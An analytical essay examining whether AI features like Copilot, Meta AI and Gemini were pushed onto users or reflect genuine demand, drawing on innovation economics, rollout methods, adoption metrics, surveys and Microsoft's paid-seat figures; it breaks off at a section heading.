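# Supply-Push Deployment of AI Features and the Evidence on User Demand

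## How AI features reach users, and what would count as demand

Since 2023, software companies have added generative AI (systems that produce text, images or summaries on request) to existing products. Microsoft put its assistant, Copilot, into Windows and the Office programs, Meta put Meta AI into WhatsApp and Instagram, and Google put Gemini into Gmail and Docs. Many of these features were switched on by default or included in subscriptions that customers already had. The companies generally present them as a response to what users want. Critics suspect that the companies added them to make use of expensive data centres or to keep up with one another. Testing either explanation of why the features were added requires deciding what would count as evidence of demand.

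In supply push, a seller deploys a feature because it has built it or needs to sell it, before there is evidence that users want it. In demand pull, a seller deploys a feature in response to wants that users have already shown by what they use, buy or request. Neither term implies that a feature is good or bad, since a pushed feature can turn out to be very useful and one that users asked for can disappoint them.

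Microsoft's *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026), a March letter to volunteer testers from the head of Windows, Pavan Davuluri, contains an example of each. Davuluri promised a taskbar that users could move to the top or side of the screen, which he called "one of the top asks we've heard from you". He next promised to cut "unnecessary Copilot entry points", meaning buttons and menu items that open the assistant, starting with those in Snipping Tool, Photos, Widgets and Notepad. The wording suggests that Microsoft placed them before it knew which ones were worth having, though it doesn't prove that nobody pressed them. The taskbar change took longer. Testers got a preview in May, and Microsoft's *Windows quality* (2026), an update from the end of July, put the wider release of the year's improvements in the autumn.

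### Push and pull in the economics of innovation

The terms "push" and "pull" come from an older debate about where inventions originate. *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) describes the two sides. The push side held that science drives technology and technology drives applications, while the pull side held that user demand starts the process.

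The economist Jacob Schmookler made the best-known case that demand drives invention. His *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (1962) treated inventions like any other good. The number of skilled inventors and the state of knowledge determine the supply, and economic conditions determine the demand. He then looked at a century of American railroads and found that share prices (his stand-in for expected profit), investment and patents rose and fell together. Share prices reached their all-time peak in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. Turning points in patents generally came one to three years after those in investment, which suggests that railroad spending encouraged invention and makes it hard to argue that waves of invention caused the waves of building.

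Schmookler also compared up to 23 industries and found that the more an industry invested, the more patents appeared for equipment it could use. *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982) reports that investment accounted for 85% to 92% of the variation in those patents, as measured by r². In Scherer's own retest, which used patents from 443 large corporations and covered 245 manufacturing industries, the share fell to 54% for equipment and to between 15% and 20% for industrial materials. The relationship was statistically significant throughout, so demand did influence invention, but less strongly than Schmookler's small sample had implied, and much more for equipment than for materials.

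Whatever its limits, this work used money spent to measure demand separately from the inventions themselves. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed the studies that had credited demand with governing innovation, and objected that most of them defined "demand factors" too broadly, including influences that belonged elsewhere. Myers and Marquis (1969), one of the pull studies that Chidamber and Kon describe, shows how this can happen. It classified successful innovations by what had prompted them, and attributed 45% to market factors, 30% to manufacturing and 21% to a technical opportunity. It then combined the market and manufacturing cases to conclude that three quarters of the innovations were responses to demand. But a firm may change a manufacturing process to cut its own costs, without hearing from any customer.

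According to Chidamber and Kon, Mowery and Rosenberg's deeper complaint was that researchers had confused human wants, which have no limit, with market demand. They proposed a stricter test, which required evidence that the firm's demand curve had shifted, so that people bought more at a given price than before. Chidamber and Kon also worry about hindsight, because most pull studies looked back at successful products and asked managers, who have some reason to credit their own reading of the market. The finding that successful products met a need is close to circular, since firms that ignore their users seldom succeed.

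Mowery and Rosenberg held that supply and demand are both crucial. The demand-pull model was eventually absorbed into models with several causes, according to *Pushes and Pulls* (2013), a history of the idea.

These economists' warning about wants applies to AI features, but their figures don't, because they were explaining invention, and deployment is a later and smaller decision. Almost everybody who writes wants help with writing, and that would justify an assistant in any program with a text box. Demand in the stricter sense would mean people choosing this feature, in this program, and spending money or effort to use it. Researchers can't observe a demand curve for a feature that is on by default and has no separate price, so most of the evidence about demand for it has to be indirect.

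### Embedded features and standalone assistants

An embedded feature is an AI function placed inside a product that people already use for something else, such as the writing tools in Notepad, Windows' plain text editor. A standalone assistant, such as ChatGPT, is an AI product that people must seek out and open themselves. More than a billion people now use AI, which is strong evidence of demand for AI in general but very weak evidence that people want it in Notepad.

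Use of standalone assistants does not reliably indicate demand for AI features embedded in other software. People open ChatGPT specifically to use AI, while someone who opens Notepad to write down a phone number comes across its AI features incidentally. A person who already has an assistant open in another window may also gain little from a second one, so heavy use of standalone assistants could reduce demand for embedded features. Low use of standalone assistants does not show a lack of demand either, because many people who would never open a ChatGPT account might welcome a button that summarises a long email thread.

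Some companies treat general AI use as evidence of demand for a particular feature. In a post introducing new tools for Photos, Paint and Snipping Tool, Microsoft said that as many as 75% of consumers use AI to have fun and be creative. One of the tools, relight, lets people with a suitable PC add up to three artificial light sources to a photograph. The 75% figure may well be right, but it would include anyone who has ever made a comic picture with any AI program. It doesn't measure how many of those people wanted to relight photographs in the Windows Photos app.

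An AI function is also distinct from the button that opens it and the brand on that button. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Windows quality update* (2026) announced that the "Ask Copilot" button had gone from Snipping Tool and Photos, and that a "Writing Tools" label had replaced the Copilot icon in Notepad. Heise's *Microsoft turns Copilot in Notepad into Writing Tools* pointed out that Notepad's AI functions stayed. A similar change came to File Explorer, the Windows file manager, in October. Claessens (2026), in *Microsoft continue de faire le tri dans Windows 11*, reported that eight Copilot commands would disappear from it while the functions behind them remained. Users may have disliked a button but liked what it did, or never noticed either, so its removal is evidence only about the button.

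### The routes by which a feature arrives

How a feature reaches people determines what their later behaviour can show about demand. An opt-in feature gives the clearest evidence because everyone who has it chose to turn it on, but counting those users misses people who would have liked the feature and never found the setting.

A default-on feature is active unless the user or an administrator turns it off. A user who leaves it on may be satisfied, indifferent, or unaware that a setting exists. The choice between opt-in and default-on features became a public argument in July 2026, when Meta paused an image-generation tool on Instagram after a week. Iowa Public Radio's *Opt in or opt out?* (2026) described consumers wondering why they had to opt out of such features. Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, compared the tool with an AI feature in Google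 Earth that lasted a day.

Automatic installation goes further by adding a whole program to the machine. In September 2025, Microsoft announced that it would install the Microsoft 365 Copilot app on Windows devices that already had its desktop Office programs (Microsoft, 2025). Administrators could opt their organisations out, but most personal users apparently could not, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft will force install the Copilot AI app*. Microsoft suspended the installations in March 2026, according to a revised notice (Microsoft, 2026), and resumed them in June. Customers in the European Economic Area were exempt. Microsoft's stated reason was that installation "simplifies access to Copilot" and helps users discover productivity features. This assumes that people would want the app if they could find it. The number of devices with the app cannot show whether that is true, because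 Microsoft installed it automatically.

Some features come with a button that users cannot remove, as Meta AI did in WhatsApp. The opt-out rate, the share of users able to turn a feature off who do so, is meaningless in these cases because nobody can turn the feature off. Other apps keep offering AI to users who have already dismissed it, as Vargas (2026) complained in *Every app on my phone has decided I need AI*. This is one columnist's experience, not survey evidence, but it identifies a form of refusal, dismissing a prompt, that a count of disabled settings would miss.

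The remaining route is to bundle the feature into an existing subscription and raise the price. In October 2024 Microsoft added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 plans for home users in Australia. The Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159 a year, and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. A year later the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took Microsoft to court. The ACCC alleges in *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept the new plan or cancel, and did not mention a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price. Subscribers could find that plan only by starting to cancel. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*, reported that the UK's competition authority opened an investigation into similar conduct in July 2026. If the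 allegation is right, a renewal at A$159 shows that the customer wanted to keep Word and Excel, but not that Copilot was worth an extra A$50 to them, because they never saw the two offers side by side.

### Chronology

The table gives the main dates for these cases. It also includes the "Copilot+ PC" label, which Microsoft introduced in 2024 for a class of AI-capable computers. Two years later, Microsoft and its partners were dropping the label, according to *Microsoft and its PC Partners Are Phasing Out the "Copilot+" Brand* (Giret, 2026). In April 2024, Meta released Meta AI more widely in WhatsApp. In May, Microsoft announced Windows Recall, which stores regular snapshots of the user's screen.

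| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Microsoft launches Copilot for consumers | ACCC |
| 2024 | Microsoft introduces the Copilot+ PC brand | Giret |
| October 2024 | Copilot joins Microsoft 365 home plans in Australia | ACCC |
| January 2025 | The same bundle goes worldwide | ACCC |
| September 2025 | Microsoft gives notice of automatic installation | Microsoft |
| October 2025 | The Australian regulator sues Microsoft | ACCC |
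| March 2026 | Microsoft pauses automatic installation | Microsoft |
| March 2026 | Microsoft promises fewer Copilot buttons | Microsoft |
| May 2026 | Microsoft reports the first removals | Microsoft |
| June 2026 | Automatic installation resumes | Microsoft |
| July 2026 | Meta pauses its Instagram image tool | Iowa Public Radio |
| July 2026 | The UK regulator opens its investigation | Stanciuc |
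| September 2026 | PC makers and Microsoft phase out "Copilot+" | Giret |
| October 2026 | Eight Copilot commands are due to leave File Explorer | Claessens |

### Four explanations and what each predicts

The route by which a feature reaches users suggests a company's motive but doesn't prove it, because a company certain that people will love a feature also has a reason to switch it on for everyone. Any given rollout could have at least four explanations.

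In the *known demand* account, the company deploys the feature because users have already shown that they want it. There should then be evidence from before the launch, such as requests in feedback channels or a trial in which people turned the feature on without prompting. After the launch, people should keep using it once the reminders stop, few should turn it off, and some should be willing to pay for it separately. The company would also have good reason to publish figures for the individual feature. The movable taskbar fits this account if, as Microsoft says, users requested it.

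The expected-demand explanation is that the company is betting users will want the feature once they have tried it, even if nobody asked for it beforehand. Chidamber and Kon give the example of the computer. IBM underestimated its eventual market by many orders of magnitude, and by using computers people came to want information in ways they could not have asked for in advance. If this explanation is right, one would hope to see the company limit releases, measure whether people come back to the feature, and withdraw it where they don't. Poor results would not refute the explanation, since a company can sincerely expect demand and be wrong, but indifference to poor results would count heavily against it. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) wrote that holiday-season figures confirmed that AI features and Copilot+ PCs had not raised sales of new Windows PCs. Microsoft announced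 its cut in Copilot buttons in March 2026, which looks like a company revising a bet. However, the same analysts also pointed to a perception that Windows 11 was less reliable than Windows 10, and the timing alone cannot show how far Microsoft was responding to that perception rather than to weak demand for AI features.

A company may deploy an AI feature to defend against rivals, so that its users don't get into the habit of going elsewhere. If so, launches should cluster soon after competitors' launches, features should be similar across companies, and prices should be at or near zero. The company might also obstruct rival assistants on its own platform, which is the issue in the dispute over Meta AI in WhatsApp. It would tolerate low use as long as rivals stayed out.

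One possible motive for deploying an AI feature is to justify investment. The company has spent heavily on data centres and chips, and wants to show investors, or itself, that the spending has a purpose. A company with this motive would set AI targets for products that have little in common, report user totals that lump many features together, and deploy the feature wherever it has the most users, whether or not the feature fits there. It would also retreat reluctantly, removing the feature's name or button but keeping the function. A shortage of computing capacity would complicate this explanation, because a company without chips to spare has less reason to give computing capacity away.

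*Microsoft veut moins de boutons Copilot dans Windows 11* (Claessens, 2026) reports that, at a trade fair in September 2026, Microsoft said it wanted AI deeper in Windows even as it removed Copilot buttons. This is consistent with a company defending its investment, but also with one that had found that people used the functions and ignored the buttons. Usage figures for each feature could show which explanation is right, but Microsoft's posts of March, May and July 2026 contain none.

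A rollout can also have more than one explanation, because a large company's designer, sales director and finance chief can back it for different reasons. Innovation researchers had the same problem decades ago. Chidamber and Kon quote a 1972 study by Langrish and colleagues, who gave one another identical facts about an innovation, asked where it had come from, and got different answers. It may be more productive to ask separately why a feature exists and why it reaches users the way it does, since the causes can differ. Many subscribers may have wanted help with writing in Word, which could explain why Microsoft built Copilot into it, but not why, if the ACCC is right, Microsoft showed customers the plan without Copilot only after they had pressed "Cancel subscription".

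## How to read adoption figures

When a company reports "adoption" of an AI feature, it may mean that customers own a program containing the feature or that they use it every day. Six possible meanings, ordered from the weakest evidence of demand to the strongest, are that a person has access to the feature, is shown it, uses it once, uses it every week, still uses it three months later, and would miss it if it disappeared. The seller controls access and display, so high figures for either show only how widely the seller distributed the feature. A single use depends on the user, but it can result from curiosity or an accidental click.

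Companies usually publish counts of active users, meaning people who used the feature in a given period. Each company chooses the period and decides which actions count as use. A monthly count includes everyone in the weekly count, plus people who used the feature less often or only once. The action that counts might be typing a request, opening a side panel, or loading a page that already contains AI-written text. Announcements generally state the period but often leave out the action.

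### The same product at 100% and at 5%

Suppose an office program has one million subscribers, and its maker adds a button that summarises documents. The table tracks these subscribers through the button's first months.

| Step | People | Share of subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| Has access | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| Saw the button in the first month | 800,000 | 80% |
| Used it at least once | 300,000 | 30% |
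| Became a weekly user | 100,000 | 10% |
| Still used it weekly three months later | 50,000 | 5% |
| Would miss it | 20,000 | 2% |

The company could truthfully announce that all its subscribers now have AI, while a critic could use the same data to report that 5% of them still use it. The company could also make weekly use look higher by dividing by a smaller group, since weekly users were 10% of subscribers but a third of the people who tried the button. If it counted everyone who saw the button as a user, it could claim 800,000 monthly users, although most of them never pressed it.

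Growth rates also depend on distribution. If the company had first released the button to a tenth of its subscribers, it would have had about 10,000 weekly users. Releasing it to everyone would then multiply that number by ten, even if nobody had become more interested in summaries.

Weekly use is the wrong test for some features. A tool that finds mistakes in a tax return may be useful only once a year, but its users might miss it badly if it were removed. Some weekly use is involuntary, because an employer requires it or the feature runs by itself. It is harder to measure whether people would miss a feature. The best method is probably to remove it for a random group of regular users and count how many look for it. Researchers can survey people instead, but people are not very good at predicting how they would react.

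### Features that appear without a request

The distinction between seeing and using a feature matters most when the feature runs unprompted. Google's AI Overviews, for example, are AI-written summaries that appear above many search results. Anyone who searches may get one, so a count of monthly users would mostly count people who saw a summary. Clicks would also be a poor measure, because someone who reads the answer and leaves has used the feature without clicking. Letting users choose between results with and without summaries would give better evidence of demand.

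Gemini in Workspace, Google's suite of office programs, drafts text in Docs when an employee asks, but it can also show a summary above an email thread that the employee may not have requested. The number of accounts that include Gemini measures only access. Apple Intelligence, a group of AI functions on Apple's newer phones and computers, includes writing tools and shortened notifications. A single user total would count someone who asked for a rewritten paragraph the same as someone whose phone shortened a message. The number of compatible devices would be even weaker evidence of demand, since people buy phones for many reasons.

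Companies do publish user numbers for some embedded features. Microsoft, which owns the professional network LinkedIn, says that more than 10 million members use its AI-powered job search every day. That is less than 1% of LinkedIn's more than 1.4 billion members, but few members look for a job on any given day. A more useful denominator would be the number of people who searched for jobs that day, and it would also matter whether they could still choose the older search. Microsoft also says that GitHub Copilot, its assistant for programmers, has 50 million users. It doesn't say what period that total covers, so the total could include people who tried the tool once and stopped using it.

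### Copilot's growth without a base

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in October 2026 that daily users of Copilot had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year (Microsoft, *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). He did not give the number of users at the start or the end. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, noted that the company gave growth rates instead of new user numbers.

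Four quarters of 50% growth would multiply the number of daily users by 1.5⁴, or about 5.1, which is close to the annual figure. If Microsoft counted users in the same way throughout, percentage growth was roughly steady over the year, with no sudden surge in the latest quarter. The rates also imply that at most a fifth of current daily users were daily users a year earlier, and that at least roughly a third were not daily users one quarter earlier. It is too early to know whether these newer users will remain daily users for three months.

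The growth rates do not show how many people use Copilot. They would fit a rise from 1 million daily users to 5 million, or from 20 million to 100 million. Five million would be a small number for a product that Microsoft can place on most office computers, while 100 million would be a major success even for a company of its size.

The rates also do not show what caused the growth. Existing users may have found Copilot more useful, organisations may have bought more licences, or Microsoft may have shown it to more people. In the same quarter, Microsoft announced it was combining its chat assistant, its coding tool and its agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) in one Copilot product for consumers and businesses. Nadella did not say whether the method of counting users had changed with the product. This was also the first full quarter after Microsoft resumed automatic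 installation of the Microsoft 365 Copilot app in June. Any of these changes could have raised the number of daily users, and the published figures do not separate their effects.

Earlier announcements don't give the missing base. TechSpot's *Satya Nadella argues that Microsoft's AI bet is paying off* reported in January 2026 that daily use had nearly tripled in a year, again without giving a number. That claim covered the consumer assistant, whereas the October figure followed the merger of the consumer and business products. TechSpot also cited an earlier total of 100 million monthly users across both products, but converting this into daily users requires knowing how often people returned. If a tenth of them used Copilot each day, the base would be 10 million, and if a third did, about 33 million.

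In July, Microsoft (2026) told investors that the time customers needed to reach "high usage" had fallen from months to days. It defined high usage as monthly active use by more than 80% of a customer's users. Under a monthly measure, one use may be enough to count an employee as active. If a customer reaches the threshold within days, most of its staff have tried Copilot, but it is too soon to know how many will continue using it.

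Microsoft also said that average weekly engagement with Copilot was on par with Outlook and Teams, its email and meeting programs. Law (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats*, took this to suggest that Copilot had moved past novelty and become a habitual tool. The inference depends on who is in the average. If 10 out of 100 licence holders used Copilot every working day and 90 never opened it, an average of active users alone would make Copilot look as habitual as email. Microsoft did not define "engagement" or say whether the average included idle licences. It also reported that conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year. This is better evidence, because people usually have to start a conversation, but "user" could again exclude everyone who stopped using Copilot.

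### Assistants that people seek out

User counts for standalone assistants avoid some of these problems, since a person generally has to open the assistant to be counted. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and over 100 million of them pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relayed a Bloomberg report in December 2026. The weekly figure was 900 million in February. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with a ChatGPT product lead, reported that ChatGPT gained 200 million users in the two months before November.

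The period over which users are counted matters when comparing such totals with those for older products. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares ChatGPT with Facebook, which took eight and a half years to reach a billion users. Facebook's 2012 figure counted monthly users, so ChatGPT reached a stricter milestone in less than half the time, although many more people were online when it launched.

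A weekly total does not show whether the same people return. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) gives better evidence because it uses data on individual accounts, which show that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time. One would expect this pattern if people found it useful and kept finding new uses. The comparison would be stronger if it included everyone who joined at a given time, because average use can also rise when the least interested people leave.

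Even a standalone assistant has features that run without a specific request. OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT handles about 20% as many search-like queries as Google, and ClawBeat reports that OpenAI counts a search whenever a question triggers a web search inside ChatGPT. ChatGPT may have run that search without the person asking for one. The figure is good evidence that people take such questions to ChatGPT, but weaker evidence that they want its search function.

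The purpose of use also matters. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified messages from consumer accounts and found that more than 70% were unrelated to work. Non-work use is weak evidence of demand for AI in office software.

People can seek out Google's Gemini through its own app, but it also comes built into Android phones and Google's office programs. A total for "Gemini users" is therefore hard to interpret unless Google separates these routes. Anthropic's Claude relies less on being built into a phone or office suite, so its user numbers would be easier to read as evidence of choice. Surveys ask the same group of people about Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, which puts all four on the same scale.

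### Surveys of use

A company's logs cover only its own users, so finding out what share of people use AI requires asking non-users too. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 online each quarter since August 2024. They weight the answers to match the population. The survey's results for measures such as earnings and hours worked are close to official statistics, which suggests that the sample is reasonably representative.

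The table shows three rounds. The older figures come from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026) and its companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, and from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* The newest come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

| Measure | First round, 2024 | Spring 2026 | August 2026 |
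|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 44.6% | 61.8% | 60.8% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% | 40.5% |
| Workers who used it for their job last week | 28.2% | 39.2% | – |
| Share of all work hours in which people use it | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

In spring 2026, 45.2% of workers said they used generative AI for their job, but it assisted with only 6.3% of all work hours. If users worked average hours, they had AI help for about one hour in seven. That is substantial for a technology this new, but much less than a reader might assume from the 45.2% figure.

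The August drop in use at work, of nearly five points, is larger than chance would normally produce in a sample of this size. One survey round is not enough to tell whether use really fell or whether the people who answered in August differed in some way that the weights did not correct. By contrast, Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reported that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Edelman's figure includes use at home, so both surveys could be right if personal use grew while use at work did not.

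Survey figures also differ because the surveys ask about different levels of use. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026), which reports research by a technology trade association, found that 75% of adults had used generative AI at least once and 30% used it daily. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) found that half of adults had used AI in the past week. That survey, run with the polling firm Ipsos in March, covered 2,021 people from a panel that Ipsos recruits by randomly sampling addresses. This method makes the panel less likely to over-represent people who spend a lot of time online. A Gallup poll of 23,717 US employees in February found that half use AI at work at least occasionally, but Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* put the daily and weekly users at 28%.

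The unit counted can change an adoption figure as much as the step measured. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) opens by stating that 57% of Americans have used AI tools, but the Census Bureau had asked whether anyone in the household had used them in the past two months. Parents who had never used AI would therefore live in an AI-using household if their teenager had used a chatbot in that period. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that in late 2025 about 18% of firms had adopted AI and 41% of workers used generative AI for their job. According to TechInformed, a third survey in the same Federal Reserve note estimated that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. A minority of firms can account for most workers because large firms employ many people, and someone who works at an adopting firm may never use AI.

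In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) describe current adoption as "widespread but shallow". They showed each worker the ten most important tasks for that person's occupation, and asked which ones the person did and which ones involved AI. Four out of five occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but only one in six exceeded 70%, and no individual task exceeded 70%. People doing very similar work differ a great deal in whether they use AI, so it is risky to conclude that everyone in an office wants a feature because some do.

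They also found that experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and that people who do tasks where AI is common are more likely to use it for their other tasks. They suggest this is because learning to use AI takes effort at first, and people then extend it to new purposes. This gives some support to the expected-demand explanation, though people can gain experience with one assistant and apply that experience to another.

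The same paper's survey measure of which tasks people use AI for had a correlation below 0.4 with measures from the chat logs of ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, and the log measures correlated no better with one another. Much of the mismatch arises because software that classifies chats usually has no information about the user's job. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing documents, a task listed for occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers. A lawyer polishing a contract and a manager tidying a report would both look like editors. A company that relied on such logs could easily overestimate demand for a general editing button and overlook the specific work people were trying to do.

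### Which assistant workers choose

None of these population figures separates standalone assistants from embedded features. The most informative comparison would record which assistants workers open when they have several, but the available surveys only approximate this. PYMNTS, a business news publisher, surveyed 2,663 US consumers in April 2026. *The AI You’re Given vs. the AI You Chose* reports that among those who use AI at work, 73% used ChatGPT, 55% Gemini and 47% Copilot. *Employees Say Claude Is the AI They Can’t Work Without* gives Claude's share as 21%. The four shares add up to 196%, so workers in this group used about two of these assistants on average.

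PYMNTS argued that ChatGPT could not be so far ahead if Copilot were the only assistant that employers allowed. That seems right, but many ChatGPT users may have no Copilot licence, so the lead does not show that people with both prefer ChatGPT. An older case comes closer to that comparison. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft reportedly 'struggling' to convince companies to buy Copilot* cites a Bloomberg report that the drug company Amgen bought Copilot for 20,000 employees, and that more than a year later employees were also using ChatGPT. They evidently wanted something that Copilot did not give them, though the number who used each tool is unclear.

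In the Epoch AI survey, Copilot led among people with paid access to AI, and Epoch AI thought this probably reflected its inclusion in Microsoft 365. Its position looks weaker in research that asks people to name their main assistant. Copilot's share as the primary chatbot fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026, while Gemini's rose from 12.8% to 15.7%, according to Recon Analytics figures reported in Futurism's *Abandon Ship*. The sample included more than 150,000 US respondents, and GeekWire reports that the firm surveys over 6,000 people a week. Futurism described the percentages as shares of Copilot's paying customers, but the Gemini figures would make more sense if the group were paying users of any assistant. The difference matters because 11.5% would be a very poor result among Copilot's own customers, but not necessarily across a whole market.

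A product can also lose market share while growing rapidly. If Copilot's users tripled while the market quadrupled, its share would fall by a quarter. Microsoft's growth figures and the decline in share that Recon reported can therefore both be correct.

The choice of sample can change how AI tools rank. In a poll by Blind, an anonymous forum for verified professionals, 31.7% of respondents named Claude as their primary AI tool at work, a larger share than any rival received, according to The American Bazaar. In the PYMNTS survey, only 21% of people who used AI at work used Claude at all. Blind's respondents chose to join the forum and answer the poll, so the poll is better evidence about professionals of that kind than about American workers.

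Who uses an assistant can be as informative as how many people use it. Morning Consult's *Microsoft Copilot Is at a Make-or-Break Moment* found that active use of Copilot was rising among AI users with lower incomes and less education, and was 16% among those aged 18 to 34. It concluded that Copilot was becoming a brand for people who do not actively choose between AI tools. PYMNTS saw a similar pattern in the share of workplace Copilot users who also use it at home, which was highest among baby boomers and older people, at 79%, and lowest, in the high 40s, among Mac users and workers who thought AI unnecessary for their jobs. PYMNTS interpreted this as a sign of distribution. It could also mean that people who first used Copilot at work came to like it, since nobody obliged them to use it at home. That would support Microsoft's claim that exposure helps people discover the product.

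There is less evidence on whether people would miss an assistant. PYMNTS found that 81% of workers who use Claude considered AI essential to their job or a significant help to their productivity, against 74% of Copilot users and 71% of ChatGPT users. The question was about AI in general, and many of these people use more than one assistant, so the answers don't show which one they would miss. Telecompaper's *GenAI now used by 75 percent of US adults* gives two figures from the trade association's survey for the pay rise that workers would want in return for giving up AI tools for a year: $2,800 for the average worker and an average of $5,600, apparently the median and the mean. The question was hypothetical, but even the lower figure suggests that many workers would miss these tools. Neither figure measures the value of any single feature.

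Embedded assistants may have better access to company data and the context of a worker's tasks, an advantage these rankings can hide. *New survey finds data gap limits workplace value as AI adoption accelerates* reports that 76% of workers surveyed by the software company Salesforce and the polling firm YouGov said their preferred AI tools lacked such access. Salesforce sells AI tools that connect to company data, so it has an interest in the finding, but the complaint is plausible. A worker might use ChatGPT for most questions and still want an assistant inside the email program for the few that depend on last month's correspondence.

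## What people buy when they can choose

Trying a free feature takes a user a few seconds, while buying one means spending money. Someone who pays separately for an AI assistant has decided that it is probably worth at least its price, so purchases are generally stronger evidence of demand than use. The price also gives a minimum figure for the assistant's value to the buyer, which user counts do not provide.

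Purchases are imperfect evidence of demand too. People pay before they know how useful a product will be, so a first purchase reflects only their expectations. A deliberate renewal is better evidence. A decision not to buy is harder to interpret, because someone who turns down an assistant at $30 a month might have paid $20, or might already have a free one that is good enough. A purchase also shows demand for the assistant only if the buyer could have bought the rest of the product without it.

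### Employers as buyers

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the version of Copilot that Microsoft sells to organisations for use in Word, Excel, Outlook and its other office programs. Microsoft reports sales in paid seats. A paid seat is one user licence an organisation has bought, whether or not anyone uses it.

The manager who buys a Copilot seat is usually not the employee who receives it. The purchase shows that the employer expected some benefit, such as faster work or lower staff costs, or at least didn't want to fall behind its competitors, but it doesn't show that the employee wanted Copilot. If a firm buys 1,000 seats and 200 people use them, Microsoft still counts 1,000. Seat counts can also understate demand, because they leave out employees who want Copilot but whose employers won't pay for it.

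Chris Miller of ATB Technologies, a Microsoft reseller, suggested that 80% of a client's users could be wasting their Copilot licences, according to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback*. Miller's firm sells advice on controlling AI bills, and he gave the figure as an illustration, not a measurement. The firm recommends giving Copilot to selected users first, which would bring the number of licences a client buys closer to the number its staff want.

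Requests from employees would be a more direct measure. In November 2026, Microsoft began limiting free Copilot use by people without a paid licence. *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses* (Millward, 2026) reports that the company advised administrators to review their settings for licence requests, so it presumably expected some employees to ask for one. The number who ask would be good evidence of what workers want, although some would only want back what they had been using free.

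### From 15 million seats to 30 million

Microsoft first gave a seat total for Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2026, more than two years after the product went on general sale. *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026) reports that the total was 15 million, or about 3.3% of the 450 million commercial seats in Microsoft 365. The total excluded consumers and employees who had only Copilot Chat, the free version included in business subscriptions. Microsoft said there were "multiples more" Copilot Chat users.

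Microsoft reported 20 million seats in April and over 30 million in July. It did not update the total for Microsoft 365, so Office 365 for IT Pros' *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (2026) estimated it at 464 million by adding half a year's growth at the usual 6% a year. The April total in the table is the midpoint between the January and July totals.

| Reported in | Paid Copilot seats | Microsoft 365 commercial seats | Share with Copilot |
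|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million | 450 million | 3.3% |
| April 2026 | 20 million | about 457 million | 4.4% |
| July 2026 | over 30 million | about 464 million | 6.5% |

These figures could indicate slow uptake. Microsoft already had contracts with all these organisations, had promoted Copilot for almost three years and had put it in programs their staff opened every day. Yet in July, more than 93% of seats still had no paid Copilot. Many employers evidently thought the free version was enough, or that $30 a month was too much.

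The growth looks much better. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (2026) reports that the January total was 160% higher than a year before, which implies about 5.8 million seats in January 2025. Microsoft added an average of 2.3 million seats a quarter during 2025, then 5 million in the first quarter of 2026 and 10 million in the second. It sold as many seats in those last two quarters as in the more than two years before them.

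Both readings can be right, because the share measures how many employers have bought and the growth measures how fast that number is changing. But April to June is a poor guide to whether the growth will last, for two reasons. It is the last quarter of Microsoft's financial year, and Office 365 for IT Pros pointed out that large deals tend to close then, when customers can get discounts on products Microsoft is keen to sell. Microsoft had also removed free Copilot from Office apps in April, which gave some employers a new reason to pay.

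A seat total for the following quarter would have been a useful test, but Microsoft did not give one in October. Millward reported that the company said the number of customers with more than 50,000 Copilot seats had risen more than eightfold in a year, compared with sevenfold in July. Large customers seem to be buying, but each purchase covers many workers who did not make the decision. A hundred such customers would account for at least 5 million seats, a sixth of July's total.

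Nadella said the 30 million seats reflected "the confidence customers are placing in us to power their AI transformation", as quoted in ABC News' *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue* (2026). That is a reasonable reading if "customers" means employers, but seat totals don't show whether their staff share this confidence.

### What employers pay for a seat

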